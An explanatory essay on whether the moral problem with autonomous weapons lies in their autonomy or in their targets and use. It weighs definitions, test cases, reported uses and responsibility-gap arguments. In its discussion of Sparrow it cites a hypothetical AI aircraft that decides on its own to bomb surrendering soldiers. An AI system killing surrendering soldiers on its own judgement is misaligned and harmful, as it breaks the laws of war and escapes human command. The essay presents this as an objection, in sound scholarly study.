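# Autonomous weapons: does the moral problem lie in the degree of autonomy or in the kind of system and its use?

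## What autonomous weapons are and how their autonomy is graded

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means applying force to it, by firing at it, diving into it or exploding beside it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded such weapons since the early 1980s, and gave the example of a gun on a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that present use is mostly cautious. Armed forces typically aim these weapons at missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, while an operator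 watches and can step in. The ICRC also sees militaries becoming less cautious as they widen the range of targets and settings and bring artificial intelligence into targeting.

Critics and defenders mostly agree on how autonomous weapons work but disagree about where the moral problem lies. On the autonomy view, the lack of a human decision to attack itself makes these weapons wrong, because a death in war should follow from a person's judgement that this target should be attacked here and now. A weapon that fires on a sensor reading leaves out that judgement, however accurate it is. In *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots gives the factual premise for this view, that sensor processing rather than a person determines the object, time and place of the attack. Horowitz, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, lists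 among the open ethical questions whether handing life-and-death decisions to machines inherently undermines human dignity. Someone who answers yes holds a version of the autonomy view.

On the system-and-context view, whether a weapon is wrong depends on its target, setting, sensors and software, and autonomy matters only through these. A ship's gun that shoots at missiles over open sea and a drone that shoots at people in a town both fire without a human decision for each shot, but they have little else in common. Horowitz comes close to this view in his interview with Schneider. He argues that, as long as people stay responsible for the use of force, a system that hits the right target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old soldier seems the better weapon. People who hold this view can still condemn a weapon outright because of what it targets or how its software behaves. They may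 well want to ban the same drone as their opponents, but the two sides disagree about the ship's gun.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a brigade expects enemy tanks in a wooded valley and has a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles while it searches. Before launching it, an officer loads a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon will treat as a target. Here the profile might combine the shape and heat signature of one model of tank. She also sets the area the munition may search and when it must stop searching.

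The munition flies to the valley, switches on its seeker and starts collecting images. Software compares each image with the profile. If the match is strong enough, the munition dives and explodes; otherwise, the software moves on to the next image. The officer decided to destroy tanks of this model in this valley before noon, but nobody chose the particular tank that the munition destroys. The ICRC says that users of such a weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

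Whether the weapon strikes only lawful targets then depends largely on how well the target profile identifies them. A false match is a person or object that fits the profile but is not a lawful target. A combine harvester with a hot engine might be one if the sensor is coarse. An armoured ambulance on the same chassis as a fighting vehicle is a harder case. A better camera may not help, because the profile describes the hull and the ambulance is protected because of the medics inside. According to the ICRC, performance can fail in the design of the profile, the accuracy of the sensor, the reliability of the software or fuse that triggers the strike, or the accuracy of the strike itself.

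### The standard definition and the loop

The usual definition of autonomous weapons comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023): weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version had "human operator", but dropping "human" changes little because the department defines an operator as a person. President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported.

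Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and report that the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars share it. They also think it is too broad to be very useful on its own. It covers missile interceptors and landmines. Read literally, it also covers attack dogs, the incendiary "bat bombs" that the United States researched in the Second World War, and perhaps a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. They propose only to restrict the definition to machines, add "if properly functioning" so that a broken weapon still counts, and let anyone using the definition add conditions to suit their purpose. For a moral inquiry, the breadth is mostly an advantage, because a definition that already included the objectionable features would settle the moral question in advance.

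The department sorts weapons into three classes. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. An autonomous weapon needs no further operator input after activation. This class formally includes operator-supervised weapons.

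Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe autonomy in terms of a loop. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, a person "on the loop" can only override, and a person "off the loop" (many writers say "out of the loop") can do neither after launch. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, attributes a typology of this kind to Human Rights Watch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" with the operator-supervised one.

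The match is rough because being able to approve an attack is different from being able to override it. A pilot who fires a "fire and forget" missile at a chosen aircraft has approved the attack, but nobody can intervene after launch. The department still classifies the missile as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target.

An operator can also approve targets without picking out each one. The department allows an operator to select a whole group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a case where this distinction is hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones at a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly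 belonged to the formation. If they do, it is hard to say that a person selected what they hit, even though the order and the drones are the same.

A weapon's grade can also change with how it is used. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the human back in the loop, even though the hardware could do more on its own. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that, contrary to a common belief, US policy does not require a human in the loop. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what counts as appropriate depends on the case.

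### Three meanings of "more autonomous"

The human's place in the loop is only one of the things people consider when they rank weapons by autonomy. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) distinguished three dimensions of autonomy and argued that they vary independently.

Autonomy can refer to how far the human has stepped back, which is what "in, on or out of the loop" describes. It can also refer to how complex the machine is. Engineers may call a tripwire or a toaster "automatic", call a rule-based system such as a programmable thermostat "automated", and keep "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict from their code. Some definitions also require that the machine can learn. There are no sharp boundaries between these categories. A demanding definition can also be politically useful. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for systems "capable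 of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition so that it could make that statement.

The remaining meaning concerns which task the machine performs. American military doctrine divides an attack into six:

- find: notice that something is there
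- fix: establish where it is
- track: follow it
- target: choose it for attack, and choose the means
- engage: apply force
- assess: check the result

Under the department's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may automate functions such as acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking the chosen ones, timing the shot and homing in, as long as the operator chooses the target. The ICRC draws nearly the same line. Its definition of autonomous weapons excludes a drone that only navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked.

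Scharre compared a landmine with a toaster. Both use a simple mechanical switch and work with no human in the loop once set. They differ in their task, and therefore in what happens when the switch closes. He concluded that "full autonomy" means nothing unless the function is specified, and noted that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already rejected the idea of "levels" of autonomy.

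The autonomy view objects to a machine selecting and engaging a target without a person approving the particular attack. In principle, the machine's complexity doesn't matter, because a pressure plate removes the human decision as completely as a neural network does. Someone who worries about sophisticated software in particular is worried about how it behaves, and that concern belongs to the system-and-context view.

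### Five weapons to test the arguments on

Five weapons make useful test cases, because each lacks a human decision for the particular strike while nearly everything else about them differs.

The Phalanx is a large radar-guided Gatling gun on warships. When more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun picks out and fires at the threats. Operators of close-in guns of this type can cancel or suspend an attack.

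The Harpy is an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that detects enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Experts also disagree about how to classify similar weapons, the missiles that home in on radar. Horowitz counts such a missile as semi-autonomous, because the pilot who fires it believes that a particular radar is there. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles among the weapons that meet the standard definition of an autonomous system. The seeker may be identical in both cases, so the disagreement seems to depend on what the pilot knew. Horowitz concedes that the radar might be on the roof of a school or hospital, and the seeker would still home in on it.

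The third case is the anti-tank munition from the valley, which targets a vehicle with a crew inside. Older versions react to simple signatures such as heat. Horowitz describes newer ones that carry an image classifier, which is software trained to sort images into categories.

An anti-personnel mine is a crude weapon that, once buried, explodes under whoever steps on it. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and says armed forces have used them far less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable consequences for civilians. The US directive does not cover mines.

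The last example is a hypothetical small drone, a quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge. Soldiers send it into a district to attack any human figure that its software classes as an enemy fighter. Nobody approves the strike or can call it off.

| Weapon | What triggers it | What it targets | Human role after activation | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Radar track of an incoming threat | Missiles and aircraft | On the loop | Rule-based |
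| Harpy | Radar emissions | Radars | Off the loop | Rule-based |
| Anti-tank munition | Heat, shape or image of a vehicle | Crewed vehicles | Off the loop | Simple sensor or trained classifier |
| Anti-personnel mine | Pressure or a tripwire | People | Off the loop | Mechanical switch |
| People-hunting drone | Image of a human figure | People | Off the loop | Trained classifier |

The first three are anti-materiel weapons, which target objects, while the mine and the quadcopter are anti-personnel weapons, which target people directly. The mine would rank lowest by complexity and the quadcopter highest, but both have the same grade on the loop scale.

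### Reported uses

There is less public evidence about autonomous drones in battle than headlines suggest. The most cited case is from Libya, where forces of the UN-recognised government began an offensive against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar in March 2020. A UN Panel of Experts later reported that drones "hunted down" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. In the passage, available in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel gives the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon programmed so that it could attack without a data link to its operator.

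Newspapers reported this as a possible first, and The Independent's headline, *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, is typical. But the experts attributed the hunting to remotely piloted combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, so the sentence does not settle which machine struck whom. The experts then describe the drones' programming, but a drone with such programming can still fly under manual control. KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, reported that the Kargu-2 can operate either way. The Independent cites a description by the drone's maker, STM, that says it uses machine learning to select and engage targets, whereas Just Security cites STM's statement that a human operator carries out the strikes and its objection to the autonomous label. Without a record of the mode in which the drones flew, it remains unclear whether they attacked anyone autonomously.

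In the war in Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often just before impact, which gives both sides a strong reason to automate the last stretch of a flight. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian drones can now fly the final kilometre on their own, perhaps with a stored library of permitted targets. Russia may have gone further. According to Just Security, in February 2025 it deployed a loitering munition called the V2U that can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. The claim that the V2U is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which had good sources but also an interest in having the claim believed.

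Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is easier to grade, though still not easy. Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and that the drones could correct their course after losing the signal, identify and rank targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact. Under the Pentagon's wording, the drones seem semi-autonomous if the aircraft on one airfield count as a specific target group. That label doesn't show how much of the choice among aircraft in a group was left to the software.

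### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for the conduct of war, applies to any weapon used in an armed conflict, whatever its degree of autonomy. Three of these rules recur in arguments about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires soldiers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

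Soldiers normally apply these rules to a target they can see or have in mind, but the officer with the loitering munition has to apply them before launch, to tanks she has not seen. The ICRC therefore treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, though it concedes that lawyers disagree about this. On its reading, she must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active, allowing for changes she can reasonably foresee. She can leave technical tasks to the machine, but the ICRC insists that she must judge for herself whether the attack is lawful and that she remains accountable for it.

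## Whether autonomy leaves no one responsible

The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, have affirmed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). But a rule like this can hold someone responsible who does not deserve blame. If a munition kills in a way that the officer who chose to use it neither wanted nor could have foreseen, convicting her would satisfy the rule and might still be unjust.

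A responsibility gap is a wrongful killing for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Such killings would strongly support the autonomy view if they resulted from the lack of a human decision, but would support it much less if they resulted from something that only some autonomous weapons have, such as poorly tested software.

### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument for a gap comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing malfunctions. The machine understands the situation and has a reason for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom to try here. His argument runs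 roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can fight a war justly unless there is someone to hold responsible for the deaths in it.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commander who sent it responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect. He argues that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone answering for it, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also gives the practical reason that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without culprits. He allows for accidents, but rules out any weapon if it is *typically* impossible to find someone responsible for the deaths it causes.

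If the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyers take on that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may do things that its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander gave the orders, but on Sparrow's account orders influence what such a machine does without determining it. The machine itself could be blamed only if it could be punished, and punishment requires real suffering. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose, because its destruction would matter as much as their deaths.

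Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes decisions that the commander does not control, yet is too immature to bear full responsibility for them. He expects that advanced weapons will also make decisions their commanders do not control, and that they will remain unable to bear full responsibility for them.

### How much autonomy the argument needs

The premises about the programmers and the commander both depend on how the machine behaves, but unpredictability alone is not enough to support them, as Sparrow himself says. If "autonomous" only meant that nobody can always predict what a weapon will hit, using one would be like firing long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who ordered the barrage remains responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow adds that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions that other long-range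 weapons don't, and he puts the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 in the same class.

A machine's choice of targets excuses the commander only if the machine acts on internal states that work like beliefs and desires, and can revise them. Sparrow admits that the exact sense in which such a machine "could" disobey is somewhat mysterious.

This is far more autonomy than the standard definition of an autonomous weapon requires, since even a pressure plate meets that definition. Sparrow's argument is therefore an objection to a class of future machines, and does not show that the lack of human approval for a particular attack makes a weapon wrong. He also thinks human approval would solve the problem only for a while. If a fighter pilot relies on an AI system to label the blips on a screen as friend or foe, and the labels are wrong, it is again unclear whom to blame, although a human pressed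 the button.

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, denies that there is any middle ground between machines that are agents and machines that aren't. In his essay *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he argues that a weapon must be one or the other in the morally relevant sense. If it isn't an agent, its behaviour results from decisions that people built into it, and it makes no moral difference whether software or an office building full of workers carries out the procedure. Each person involved is responsible according to what they knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure in battle. If the weapon is an agent, however, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It may also have rights, and reprogramming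 it or making it fight could wrong it.

Robillard seems to be right about the weapons that armies have now. The either/or argument does seem to overlook partial responsibility, since children are agents but only partly responsible. But a child has a mind of its own before anyone recruits it, and nobody has shown that a heat seeker or an image classifier has anything comparable.

A reader's comment under his essay raises a more practical worry. Some people train the software, others set the rules for firing and others send the weapon out, and each may contribute so little that a court cannot sensibly divide the blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) repeats a classification by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who separate gaps in culpability (nobody is to blame) from gaps in moral and public accountability (nobody can explain why it happened) and in active responsibility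 (nobody was in a position to prevent it). An army could easily have a culpable commander but no explanation, because nobody may be able to reconstruct why a neural network fired. The relatives whom Sparrow worries about would then learn who was to blame but not why the attack happened.

Other critics accept that someone must answer for every death and try to identify who. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the chain of command, which already spreads responsibility over many ranks. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, where someone of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. A volunteer has less reason to complain of unfairness than an officer who is blamed afterwards, but volunteering gives them no more influence over the weapon.

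### Error as an engineering tolerance

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from Sparrow's example of child soldiers. They grant that children can cause deaths for which nobody is fully responsible. But they hold that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in and around Uganda. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligence at best, and it is no excuse that the person was nearly competent. They think the same applies to nearly autonomous machines.

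They do find a smaller gap, one that engineers accept. Every engineered system has a tolerance level, by which they mean the reliability it ought to have, given the consequences of failure and who would bear them. Suppose a bridge is meant for vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because building every bridge to survive such floods would use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

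For weapons, regulators would have to set the tolerance level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions for which it was set. Anyone who failed would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Even if they all did their duty, some civilians might still die. Simpson and Müller imagine a permissible weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They say nobody would be blameworthy for those deaths, though someone might still be responsible in a weaker sense. For example, a drug company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates after taking its malaria pills, even if it was right to sell them.

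One objection is that morality should not tolerate any such deaths, because the people at risk never agreed to it and the weapon's owners get the benefit of keeping their own soldiers out of danger. Simpson and Müller compare this to a world in which only toads own cars and the other animals walk. They test the objection with a population of 20 million people and several policies for lowering a risk of death, the first two of which come from the philosopher James Lenman.

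| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, and they can reasonably object to that. Under G nobody is worse off than before, although the gains are unequal. H would be fairer still, but robots cannot achieve it because they remove the risk to soldiers and leave some to civilians.

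Simpson and Müller say that robots are like policy G as long as civilians' risk of unjust death is lower when robots fight too than when only humans fight. They also require the risk with robots to be as low as is technologically feasible. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", though a weapon that failed either test would be impermissible.

On this account, as on the system-and-context view, autonomy matters only through its effect on the risk. But the comparison is doubtful for two reasons. First, it assumes that the humans would have fought anyway. If an army launches a raid only because it can send robots, the civilians would otherwise have faced no raid, so the robots have made them less safe. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that robots may make war more likely, but treat this as a separate objection. It also affects which baseline to use. Second, a lower average risk can hide a higher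 risk for some people. A weapon could lower the risk across a district but raise it for men who carry long tools, because its software mistakes the tools for rifles. For those men it would be policy F, which Simpson and Müller reject.

Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, accepts that a weapon which frequently left nobody responsible would be ruled out. But he expects autonomous weapons to make responsibility easier to establish, because many killings in war already go unattributed and a machine that stores its sensor data and instructions would give investigators better evidence than they usually have. He seems right that these records would be better evidence of what happened and who ordered it, but it is less clear that they would explain why a classifier matched the wrong person.

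Peter Königs holds that responsibility gaps exist but need not trouble anyone. Champagne argues in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that calling something a "responsibility gap" already implies that it is a problem. Perhaps it does, but that mostly shows that "gap" is the wrong word for the deaths in the flood.

### Tracking and tracing

If too little control creates the gap, the right kind of control should close it. Campaigners call this meaningful human control, the demand that people understand an attack well enough and keep enough influence over it. Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013 without saying in detail what it required. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, takes it to mean whatever kind of control avoids responsibility gaps. There is still no agreement on what it requires. Hepworth, Assaad and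 colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that the UN's expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They would replace "control" with "command" because they think "control" suggests micromanaging the machine.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the most developed account. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which holds that you are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is your own. A person acting from a phobia fails the first test, and a brainwashed person fails the second. When someone acts through a weapon, the weapon becomes part of the process, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the tests into two conditions that the people and machines involved must meet as a whole.

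The *tracking* condition says that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so in the actual case and also if the facts were different. For example, it would have to register whether or not there were children at the target. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it did so by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

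The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of the strike. A drunk driver who crashes was unable to drive safely at the time, but we trace responsibility for the crash back to the decision to drink.

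Both conditions are compatible with a high degree of autonomy and with deliberate wrongdoing. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty for that reason. Control can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but think the army is responsible for how it is used, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap here, since nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

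Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks the tracking condition is too demanding. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F. A colleague is coming whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous, which is a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat cannot respond to this or any other reason, yet it is plainly under his control. Wood then imagines a smarter thermostat that learns to estimate how warm he feels, detects his thick sweater and cools the room. He also supposes that he can change the setting only in the early morning. Wood says that if the colleague falls ill, he himself had control and forgot to use it well. He adds that the law of war nowhere requires weapons to track reasons.

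A defender of tracking can plausibly reply that the condition applies to the thermostat together with its owner, and an owner who can walk over and turn the dial does respond to reasons. But in the version that locks after breakfast, nothing in the office can respond if the colleague rings at noon to say she is coming, and it sounds odd to say that Wood controls the temperature at that point. He may still be to blame for installing a thermostat that locks, but tracing already covers that, as it covers the drunk driver. So the example shows that Wood can remain responsible after losing control, but not that he had control throughout.

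The defender can also say that how responsive a system must be depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to meet the tracking condition by simplifying the surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars a lane without cyclists. A weapon that cannot recognise civilians may likewise meet that condition where there are none. Wood relies on much the same method, so the two sides are closer than the thermostat example makes them seem. They still disagree about reasons that arise after launch, such as an enemy's surrender.

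### Limits set before launch

Wood argues that people can exercise meaningful control in advance. A drone with one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The user can also choose the area and the hour, set the weapon to switch itself off, require several sensors to agree, and give it a list of markings it must never strike. Borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, Wood distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the weapon's rules, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control depends on the policy loop. Demanding human control of each attack would in effect ban autonomous weapons, including the anti-missile systems that hardly anyone objects to.

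He calls a weapon used in this way *will-extending*. The user wants certain things destroyed in a certain place, understands the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, and sends it to do that. The outcome may still be bad. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is shooting controls the grenade, even though he knows that civilians may be inside and cannot know where the fragments will go. On Wood's view, even someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, and is using it criminally. Wood therefore treats an unpredictable weapon mainly as a problem of distinction, because its user cannot limit its effects to lawful targets.

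With a *will-offloading* system, people let the machine's output replace their own judgement. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to an analyst, who may make every final choice and yet only go along with the recommendations. So an officer who carefully plans the flight of an off-the-loop munition may exercise more control than an operator in the loop who approves what the software recommends. The operator also risks being in what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes as a "moral crumple zone", where the person nearest the machine takes the blame for failures of the whole organisation.

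*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proves a mathematical result that also bears on such mixed arrangements. It sets four conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals: they must have contributed to the outcome, they must not answer for more than they could foresee, at least one of them must bear a real share, and the shares must add up to the whole. In the paper's model, no scheme can meet all four once the machines' autonomy passes a certain threshold and a loop of influence runs through both people and machines. The paper is not about weapons, but an analyst and a targeting program that keep reacting to each other form such a loop, while a munition that nobody can reach after launch seems not to. Simpson and Müller would presumably drop the requirement that the shares add up, since they allow that some deaths are nobody's fault.

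Wood's argument has limits, some of which he states. He assumes that users act in good faith and know their weapon, and he excludes software that keeps learning in the field. These are large assumptions about training, honesty and software, but none of them requires a human decision for each strike. Wood (2024) had earlier argued more bluntly that in almost all cases some person is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows.

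### The gun, the mine and the drone

Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise if a Phalanx gun shoots down a friendly aircraft. According to Müller, the commander in charge sets the gun to "weapons free" only when it is nearly certain that fast, missile-like objects nearby are hostile. If the commander set the gun to "weapons free" with friendly flights in the area, the commander is to blame. If the radar fell short of its specification, the manufacturer or the maintenance crew is to blame. If everyone took proper care and a freak coincidence made the gun misidentify the aircraft, it was an ordinary accident.

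The anti-personnel mine is a harder case. Its mechanism is completely predictable, but nobody can predict whom it will kill, because it may lie in the ground for years. Sparrow says that when armies use such weapons, no one takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. But a court could fairly blame the people who laid the mine, since they knew that it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. The complaint is really that they never decided who should die, not that there is nobody to blame. This complaint is closer to the autonomy view than Sparrow's main argument is, because it does not depend on a sophisticated machine. It also applies to much else, including artillery fire into a wood, which kills soldiers whom nobody picked out. Sparrow does not object to artillery on this ground. The mine is worse, it seems, because it kills civilians and goes on doing so long after anyone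 has a reason to kill.

The people-hunting quadcopter comes closest to leaving a real gap in responsibility. Suppose it kills a farmer because its classifier mistook his hoe for a rifle. A human looking at the same picture might have noticed the hoe, so requiring human approval might have saved him. But someone decided to send the drone without that check, and that person may still be responsible for the death. If tests had shown that the drone often confuses tools with rifles, anyone who knew this and still sent it over farmland was reckless. If the manufacturer hid the results, the manufacturer is to blame.

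That leaves errors that nobody could have foreseen after proper testing, and cases where the engineers knew about the hoes and the officers didn't. The latter seem less like a gap than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, since someone put the drone into service without making sure that its users understood it. But when the error was unforeseeable, no one is to blame for the death. This gap arises because an officer cannot fairly answer for a sort of error that nobody had reason to expect. She never knows *which* target an autonomous weapon will strike, but she can answer for that if she knows what *sort* of thing it will strike and how often it will be wrong.

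Autonomy makes this worse in one respect. When humans are off the loop, nobody can correct a mistake that appears after launch, so the people who launch the weapon have to foresee more. But they can decline to launch it. An officer who has no idea how often the classifier mistakes a hoe for a rifle is aware of her ignorance, and if she sends the drone into a farming district anyway, she is to blame for what it does there.

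## Whether killing by machine is disrespectful in itself

Suppose engineers perfect the people-hunting quadcopter. It never mistakes a hoe for a rifle, it recognises people who are surrendering, and it kills only enemy fighters whom a soldier could lawfully have shot, so there are no errors for anyone to answer for. Some philosophers think sending it would still be wrong. If they are right, at least some weapons are wrong because no person decides on the attack. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that a machine could ever tell combatants from civilians this well, but he thinks we have to imagine one that could to see whether killing by machine is wrong in itself.

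The drone can be compared with weapons that people already accept. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, mentions the AMRAAM, a "fire and forget" missile that pilots generally use radar data to launch at aircraft beyond their sight. It has caused no particular moral outcry. Artillery crews rarely see their victims either. An argument against the drone that applies equally to these weapons isn't really about autonomy, though it may still be a good argument. The Phalanx gun is a different case because its targets are missiles. If an argument against the drone gives us no reason to object to the gun, it must depend on more than the missing human decision.

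### What sending a robot expresses

Sparrow's responsibility argument assumed a machine so sophisticated that its choices came between the commander and the killing. In Ethics & International Affairs (2016), he focused more on less sophisticated machines, where it still makes sense to say that the commander killed people and used a machine to do it. He argued that even then the commander may stand in the wrong moral relation to the people killed. He took the idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who based the rules of war on respect for persons. On this view, you may try to kill an enemy soldier, but you must still treat him as a person while you do it.

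It isn't obvious how a robot would prevent this. Sparrow concedes that an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know whom she will kill, and that someone who lays a mine can't know. If respect required knowing the victim, these weapons would be disrespectful too.

Sparrow therefore turns to what the act expresses. Respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a corpse doesn't hurt the dead soldier, yet people widely regard it as a war crime because of the contempt it shows. Sparrow thinks most people see sending a robot to kill someone in a similar way, and that this shared understanding makes it disrespectful. He would class autonomous weapons with poison gas, as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves.

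Artillery passes this test, since hardly anyone thinks that firing a shell expresses special contempt. But the argument is then only as strong as the convention it relies on, and Sparrow accepts that meanings can change. Many people once considered submarine warfare profoundly unethical, but it became normal, while gas warfare did not. He thinks robots might or might not become accepted. It is odd to call a weapon evil in itself if people could make it acceptable by getting used to it. A defender can fairly reply that conventions bind us while they last. For example, the fact that spitting on a grave might have been a blessing in some other society doesn't excuse doing it in ours.

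The convention also may not concern autonomy. One of Sparrow's examples is the public's discomfort in 2016, when American police killed a man with an explosive charge on a bomb-disposal robot, but he admits that the robot was not autonomous. If what disturbs people is robots killing people, they should be just as disturbed when a human approves each attack.

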